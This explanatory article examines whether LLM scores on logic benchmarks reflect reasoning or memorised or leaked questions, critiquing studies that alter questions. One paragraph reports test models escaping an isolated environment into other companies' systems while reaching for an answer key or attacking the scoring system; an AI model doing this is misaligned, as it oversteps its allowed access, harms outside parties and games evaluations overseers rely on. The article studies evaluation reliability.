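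Blocking Hugging Face or restricting the sources searched does not always prevent leakage. Valyu Deep Research seems to search mainly scholarly sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. It found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark whose questions are based on PubMed papers.

Some developers now take precautions. According to a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, the company blocked sites known to discuss the exam when it gave Claude Mythos Preview search tools. Another Claude model then read all the transcripts, and Anthropic marked an answer as wrong if Mythos had taken it from one of those sites. Mythos scored 64.7% under these rules and 56.8% without tools, though some of the gain may have come from running code.

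Angulo and colleagues reviewed 38 documents, including developers' system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully described a check for whether models had seen the questions in training, and none covered every way a model could have been exposed to them. These figures are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed, but the gap in reporting is large.

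Cutting off web access, the obvious remedy, can fail with capable agents. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation found that they had been trying to attack the scoring system. OpenAI had relaxed its safety settings for that test, so the incident shows that such escapes are possible but not how common they are.

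### When exposure matters

A model that has seen a question may still be able to work out the answer itself. Han and colleagues found that agents answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, did no better on questions they had located copies of. Seeing a question beforehand matters most when the model would otherwise get it wrong, so the same leak can distort scores more on Humanity's Last Exam than on an easy test.

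What a model learned from the exposure also matters. Memorising "the key is in the blue box" helps it answer only that puzzle. Practising on thousands of LogiQA questions, however, may teach it to notice when an option reverses a conditional, which is much of what the exam tests. Law school applicants also practise on old LSAT papers, and people still treat their scores as genuine.

Training on similar questions doesn't guarantee a good score. RoBERTa, for example, had such training and still scored poorly on LogiQA in 2020. Stronger models can probably learn more from the same training, including patterns that help only on questions written by the same examiners.

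Whether such practice counts as contamination depends on the claim. Practising on civil service logic questions is fair preparation if the claim is that a model is good at those questions, but a score achieved after heavy practice on one kind of question is weaker evidence that the model reasons well in general. To test this, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing details that shouldn't affect the reasoning, such as names and numbers, and checking whether the score holds.

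## Do scores hold up when the questions are altered?

A solver who works out an answer should still reach it when someone changes details that don't affect the reasoning. If the three boxes in the key puzzle become drawers and the key becomes a coin, the logic stays the same, but someone who only remembers "the blue box" can't solve it. Researchers have changed the wording, options or format of benchmark questions in ways that kept the right answer known. The resulting drops in score ranged from about one percentage point to more than 70, depending on the change and the model.

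### Four reasons for a lower score

A model may score lower on altered questions because it had memorised the originals, but there are at least three other explanations, and each needs its own check.

| Possible reason for the fall | Check |
|---|---|
| The model remembered the original question or its answer | Make the same change to questions the model can't have seen |
| The altered question is harder | Give both versions to people |
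| The format is unfamiliar | Explain the format, give practice in it, or use it with trivial content |
| Some altered questions are ambiguous or have a wrong key | Have experts solve them without seeing the key |

If a model's score falls by 15 points after the questions are changed and people's scores fall by 6, added difficulty explains perhaps 6 of the 15 points. This is a rough estimate, because people and models don't find the same things hard. If making the same change to brand-new questions also lowers the model's score by 15 points, memory of the old questions can't be the cause. Most studies run only one or two of these checks.

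### Shuffling the options and removing the right one

Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, altered ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0 directly. In one version they shuffled the answer options, to catch models that remember the position of the answer. In another they replaced the right option with "none of the other options is correct", which then became the right answer. These are GPT-4's scores:

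| Benchmark | Original | Options shuffled | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 87.4% | 84.1% | 14.5% |
| LogiQA | 43.2% | 52.8% | 10.1% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 52.3% | 26.2% | 17.3% |

Bao and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the datasets in training without learning to reason in general. But random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4 scored well below that in the last column, so it must have favored particular wrong options.

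There are several possible reasons for this. The instructions required models to return only a letter, so GPT-4 could not write out steps. They also included the sentence "You can also say there is no correct answer", which might have led a model to reply in words rather than with the letter of the new option. The replacement also doesn't work equally well for every question. About a fifth of ReClor's test questions ask which option most strengthens or weakens an argument. When the strongest option is removed, the next strongest may still strengthen or weaken the argument a little, and a careful reader could reasonably choose it over "none of the other options is correct".

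Shuffling the answer options can't make a question easier, yet it raised GPT-4's score on LogiQA by almost ten points. On LogiQA 2.0 it halved GPT-4's score, leaving it near chance. Bao and colleagues regard LogiQA 2.0 as the most reliable of the three because it came out too late for GPT-4's training, but in that case GPT-4 can't have memorised the answer positions, so memorisation can't explain the drop. A mistake in running or marking the tests seems at least as likely an explanation. When both changes were made together, GPT-4 scored 16.86% on both LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0, and GPT-3.5 scored 25.83% on both, which looks like a copying error.

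The study also tested older-style models trained on the benchmarks. After training on all three datasets, one of these models, MERIt, scored 96.6% on ReClor, but 24.4% when the right option was replaced with "none of the other options is correct". MERIt reads the passage and question with only one option at a time, so it can't see the other options when it scores the replacement. Its lower score is therefore due more to its design than to memorisation. Adding altered questions to the training data improved models' scores markedly, which suggests that the unfamiliar format was part of the problem.

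Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, repeated the replacement on 13,346 questions from MMLU, the public test of college subjects, and, as a check, on 950 from an unpublished Spanish university entrance exam. They also tried to remove questions where the replacement wouldn't make sense.

When the questions were altered, models lost on average 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Memory of the exact questions can't explain the fall on the private exam, so it probably explains little of the similar fall on MMLU. The seven-point difference might be due to models having seen MMLU questions in training, or to the different subjects.

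The three researchers also report that scores fall more in a question's original language than in translation, which would be another sign of exposure to the questions, but their own results hardly support this. Averaged over the models, scores on MMLU fall 57% in the original English and 58% in Spanish, and scores on the private exam fall 50% in both languages.

A better explanation is that models may have learned from ordinary exams to avoid "none of the others", which is a common option there but seldom the right one. GPT-3.5's score on MMLU in English fell from 66% to 9%, which is far below chance and consistent with avoiding that option. Stronger models lost less. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 89% to 65% on MMLU and from 92% to 77% on the private exam.

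*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that people and models show parallel patterns on questions with a "None of the above" option. Adding "All of the above" as a fifth, wrong option barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation with the original scores was 0.990), whereas "None of the above" changed it more (0.869). The larger change therefore comes from that option and not just from having an extra one.

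By 2026, these changes no longer lowered scores much, at least on exam logic. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu and colleagues made both changes to the 6,235 questions of LogiEval, which include civil service and law school questions. No model lost more than 1.85 points when "None of the above" replaced the right option, or more than 1.7 when the options were reordered, and several gained slightly. These are the same doubtful full-set scores that look as if they came from samples of about 200 questions, but even a sample of that size would have revealed a 20-point fall.

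The newer models could write up to 65,536 tokens before answering, while GPT-4 in 2023 could give only a letter. This probably explains part of the improvement, but the models, questions and prompts also changed.

### Stable averages can hide changed answers

A model's average score can stay the same while its individual answers change. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to two versions of the same problem about what is in front of or behind what. Adding irrelevant statements barely changed GPT-5 Mini's average score, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right.

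Some answers would change from right to wrong even if the questions were unaltered, because a model may answer the same question differently on two tries. If it has a probability *p* of getting a question right, the chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. GPT-5 Mini would therefore have to be uncertain on at least 0.148 / 0.25 = 59% of the questions for random variation alone to change 14.8% of its answers from right to wrong. That is possible, so the cleanest check would be to ask the unaltered questions twice and count how many answers change from right to wrong.

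In the same study, putting the statements in a new order changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting them completely lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. The rewriting includes turning statements around, so that "A is in front of B" becomes "B is behind A". The two sentences mean the same thing, but a solver has to do a little more work to relate the second one to the other statements.

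Other studies change the logical form. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* uses sets of conditions that must all hold at once, and reorders the conditions, renames the variables or adds filler. It reports sharp changes in performance when the structure of a problem changes, even if its surface statistics stay the same. *Don’t Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) tests models on questions with disguised logic and notes that rewording or disguising a question often makes models falter, even if the new version is equivalent. Such disguises leave the answer unchanged but may well make it harder to reach, and only a comparison with people can show how much harder.

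### Writing a language in a different spelling

Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, compared scores on original and altered versions of 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each problem gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate more. A model that already knows the language can answer without doing this, so the researchers changed the spelling but not the rules.

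Turkish has a suffix meaning "without". It is *-siz* after a last vowel *e* or *i*, and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. So *ev* (house) gives *evsiz* (homeless), and *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz* (unsalted). Suppose, for illustration, that we swap *e* with *o*, *i* with *u*, and *s* with *k* everywhere:

- *ev* and *evsiz* become *ov* and *ovkuz*
- *tuz* and *tuzsuz* become *tiz* and *tizkiz*

After the letters are swapped, a solver can still see that the vowel in the suffix depends on the last vowel of the word, but knowing Turkish no longer helps. Vowels that take the same suffix have to be swapped together. If *e* changed places with *o* while *i* and *u* stayed the same, *o* and *i* would share a suffix. Those two vowels differ in tongue position and lip shape, so the rule would look arbitrary. Specialists therefore listed the allowed swaps for each problem, and two medallists from the international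 olympiad confirmed that a sample of the new versions could be solved by the same steps.

The best models answered about 59% of the original questions correctly. No model got more than 48% on the respelled ones, the score of GPT-5. The study ran several checks on what lay behind the fall:

- **People.** The researchers gave 172 people either an original or a respelled problem, at random, from six fairly easy ones. Scores were 5.7 points lower on the respelled problems. On the same six problems, models fell by 8.6 points on average, but reasoning models by only 5.8.
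- **Unpublished problems.** Some models also tried five problems from 2025 that were not yet online. The fall was about as large as on the older problems, so it can't be due only to remembered answers.
- **Missing information.** When the researchers removed the examples needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right and 2% of the respelled ones. It could, for instance, translate "A doctor went to Wales" straight into Welsh.
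- **Unusual letter sequences.** Models read text in chunks, and an odd spelling might break into unhelpful ones. Forcing one model to read letter by letter didn't help, but that model scored below 9% on every version, so this is a weak test.

Together these checks suggest that the models were using their knowledge of real languages, which is different from having seen the questions. On the harder problems, scores fell more for languages with more speakers. They dropped by nearly 60 points on a Japanese, a Finnish and an Italian problem. It is legitimate for a model to translate Finnish using what it already knows of the language, but its score is then no evidence that it can work out a language's grammar from examples.

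About 86 people took each version. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error on the difference between the human averages would be about ten points either way. The finding that reasoning models' scores fell no more than people's covers only the six easy problems, and the gap between originals and respellings could be larger on hard ones.

### New names for the zebra puzzle

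In a "zebra" puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, each with a different nationality, drink, pet and so on. The solver fills in a complete grid using clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee". The best-known versions have five houses and five categories, and many websites publish their solutions.

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, took two of these famous puzzles and made 19 variants of each, most of them with new content. Some variants replace a whole category, such as drinks with hobbies, and others change only the items within a category, such as yellow to azure. The logic of the clues stays the same. Placing each item in a random house would get 20% of the cells right on average.

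GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored almost perfectly on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores dropped as more of its five categories changed, reaching about 20% when all five had changed. They did no better when every item was replaced with a similar one from the same category. DeepSeek R1's scores held up when one or two categories changed, then declined as more did.

When only some categories had changed, R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made errors in the changed ones. We would expect this pattern from a model that remembers parts of the published solution. A solver who worked from the clues wouldn't show it, because the clues link the rows and an error in one usually spreads to others.

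Beyer and Reed also created 4,250 new puzzles. The open models they tested scored about as well on new puzzles of the same size as on the disguised famous ones, further evidence that the disguise removed an advantage and didn't just add confusion. The study didn't test people, but replacing yellow with azure should make little difference to a person who hasn't memorized the solution. The results cover only three variants for each kind of change and models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models solve harder puzzles.

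*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) contains a less clear case. Its zebra puzzles with six or seven houses include distracting clues, and those with eight do not. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini did significantly better on the eight-house puzzles. The paper suggests that models may have seen zebra puzzles in training, but not ones with distracting clues. However, distracting clues also give the solver more to sort through, and the two explanations are hard to separate without new puzzles of the same size, some with distracting clues and some without.

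### LogiHard: options about options

Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that shuffling and "None of the above" are too mild, because the solver still has to find a single right option. Their alternative, LogiHard, turns the old options into numbered statements and writes new options that combine them. Several of the new options can be right, and the solver has to select every right one.

The salmon question from LogiQA can serve as an example. Salmon are swimming in Flower Bay, which they do only when the trees on the shore are bare, so the right answer was that the leaves have gone. The four old options become statements:

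- I. There is a dam downstream.
- II. There are many sea eagles and brown bears in the bay.
- III. The trees have lost their leaves.
- IV. Sea eagles and brown bears eat salmon.

A LogiHard version might then offer these six options:

- A. I or III
- B. Only II
- C. Not II
- D. II or IV
- E. Not III
- F. Not I and not IV

The method marks statement III as true and the other three as false, then derives the answer key. A is correct because III is true, and C and F are correct because II, I and IV are false. The solver must answer exactly "A, C, F".

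A program can produce any number of these questions at four levels of difficulty. The easiest level uses only options like B, the next adds "or", the next adds "not", and the hardest adds combinations like F. Liu and colleagues used the written steps of one model, Kimi K2.5, to rank the LogiEval questions by difficulty and kept the top 2,000. They converted 539 of these, all with four options and one right answer, and left the other 1,461 in their original format for comparison.

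Each model then took an adaptive test of up to 60 questions on each group, in which its previous answers determined the difficulty of the next question. The table shows some of the 12 models.

| Model | Hard questions, original format | Hard questions, LogiHard format | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 31.7% | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 30.2 |
| GLM-5 | 69.7% | 38.3% | 31.4 |
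| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 23.3% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.7% | 5.0% | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.7% | 16.7% | 56.1 |

Scores fell by 25.8 to 56.1 points across all 12 models. The range in the paper's abstract, 31% to 56%, leaves out GPT-5.4, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Thirty graduate volunteers answered 30 hard questions in both formats, and their scores fell much less, from 84.0% on the originals to 79.5% in the new format.

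Converting 128 MMLU questions gave a similar fall, from 90% to 43%, so the effect isn't peculiar to logic exams.

### What the LogiHard fall measures

The lower scores are unlikely to come from models losing the benefit of memorised answers. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised the original answer can only guess at the new options. But the new format adds a task on top of the old one, and memory of the old answer still helps. A model that remembers that the leaves are gone knows that statement III is right, and can work out A to F from that without reading the passage.

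The new task is also harder to pass by guessing. With six options there are 63 possible non-empty answers, so blind guessing succeeds about 1.6% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question. After correction for guessing, GLM-5's score falls from (69.7 − 25) / 75 = 60% to (38.3 − 1.6) / 98.4 = 37%, a drop of about 22 points instead of 31.

A model also has to judge every option correctly to get credit for a question. Suppose it judges each of six options correctly 85% of the time, independently. It would then get 0.85⁶ = 38% of the questions right, which is GLM-5's score. People who judged each option correctly 96% of the time would get 78%, close to their actual score of 79.5%. Under these assumptions, an 11-point gap on single options produces a gap of about 40 points on whole questions.

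Liu and colleagues examined 408 wrong answers by hand. In 367 of them (90%), the model failed to turn its judgements of the four statements into the right set of options. Only 86 (21%) contained an error in the logic itself, and some had both problems. In 58% of all responses in the new format, the model stopped after finding one or two right options, even though it had identified others in its written steps and the instructions said to select every correct option. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training on single-answer questions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on the new format.

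The fall in scores therefore measures thoroughness in a new kind of task more than it measures logic. This matters for LogiQA and ReClor because a model can reason well about a question and still tick too few boxes.

Some answers marked wrong may be correct. LogiHard treats every statement that doesn't follow from the passage as false. In the salmon example, the passage doesn't rule out eagles and bears in the bay, so someone who reads "Not II" as "there aren't many eagles and bears" should reject it. In the answer key, "Not II" is correct because it means "II isn't the answer". The instructions to the models don't explain which reading to use.

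Altering questions causes more problems when they ask for the best option. In one of the paper's examples, a scholar notices that ethnic groups that avoid tobacco and alcohol live 5 to 10 years less than those that don't, and concludes that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan. The question asks which statement most effectively challenges this conclusion. The original answer is statement II, that the abstaining groups also have a monotonous diet very high in calories. Statement III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of the two deadliest cancers.

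Claude Opus 4.6 answered that II and III both challenge the scholar, and so rejected the option "Not III and not IV". That option is correct according to the key, and the paper presents Claude's answer as a typical failure to combine judgements. But III plainly does challenge the scholar, even if II does so more effectively. The original question has one best answer, and the conversion turned "less effective" into "false". Liu and colleagues report that software checked every converted question, but a logical check can't catch this error, because the questions are consistent with the key and the key rests on a false assumption.

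The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

- People answered a fixed set of 30 questions, while the adaptive test chose different questions for each model. An adaptive test seeks out questions near the limit of the test-taker's ability, so the percentages aren't comparable.
- People answered the same 30 questions in both formats. If they did the original version first, they already had an opinion about which statement was right.
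- The models' two scores come from different questions, since the 539 converted questions are not in the comparison group. Some of each fall may come from the questions and not the format.
- Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from Kimi K2.5's written steps on the original, not from how often people or models got the new version right.

Most of the models' scores in the new format are consistent with a count of correct answers out of 60 questions, the maximum (GLM-5 got 23). With 60 questions, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the order of GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 means little. The overall drop is much more certain, because all 12 models fell by at least 25 points.

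To separate the reasons, researchers could tell the model which of the four statements is right and ask only for the matching options. A model that still failed would be having trouble with the format. They could also add a sentence explaining that "Not II" means "II is not the right answer", give two worked examples, and have experts answer the converted questions without the key. If scores still fell after these checks, the fall would be much better evidence of a weakness in reasoning.

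### Four versions of an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), examines a different kind of failure with a benchmark of 544 short, easy prompts. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions of one task. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The writers kept a task only if people could solve it without special knowledge and it would look absurd for a leading model to fail it.

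The five best models got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on a single try. They got at least one of the four versions right in every family, but all four right in only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% across the five models. Among the 18 models tested, the largest gap between the share of families with at least one version right and the share with all four right was 80.1 percentage points.

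Most of the fall from 97% on single prompts to 86% on all four would occur even if the alterations made the questions no harder. If a model gets each prompt right 97% of the time, independently, it gets all four right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. A person who makes a careless slip on three questions in a hundred would show the same fall. If the models failed completely on a few families and never on the rest, the all-four score would be close to 97%. Instead, their errors are scattered over many families, and a model that fails on one version of a task can usually do another.

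Kelly and colleagues also filtered the tasks, keeping one only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The five included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

Of the wrong answers, 73% were errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Longer reasoning recovered far fewer of the points lost this way than of those lost on text and symbols. LogiQA and ReClor contain no images, so the text part of the benchmark is the closest comparison for them.
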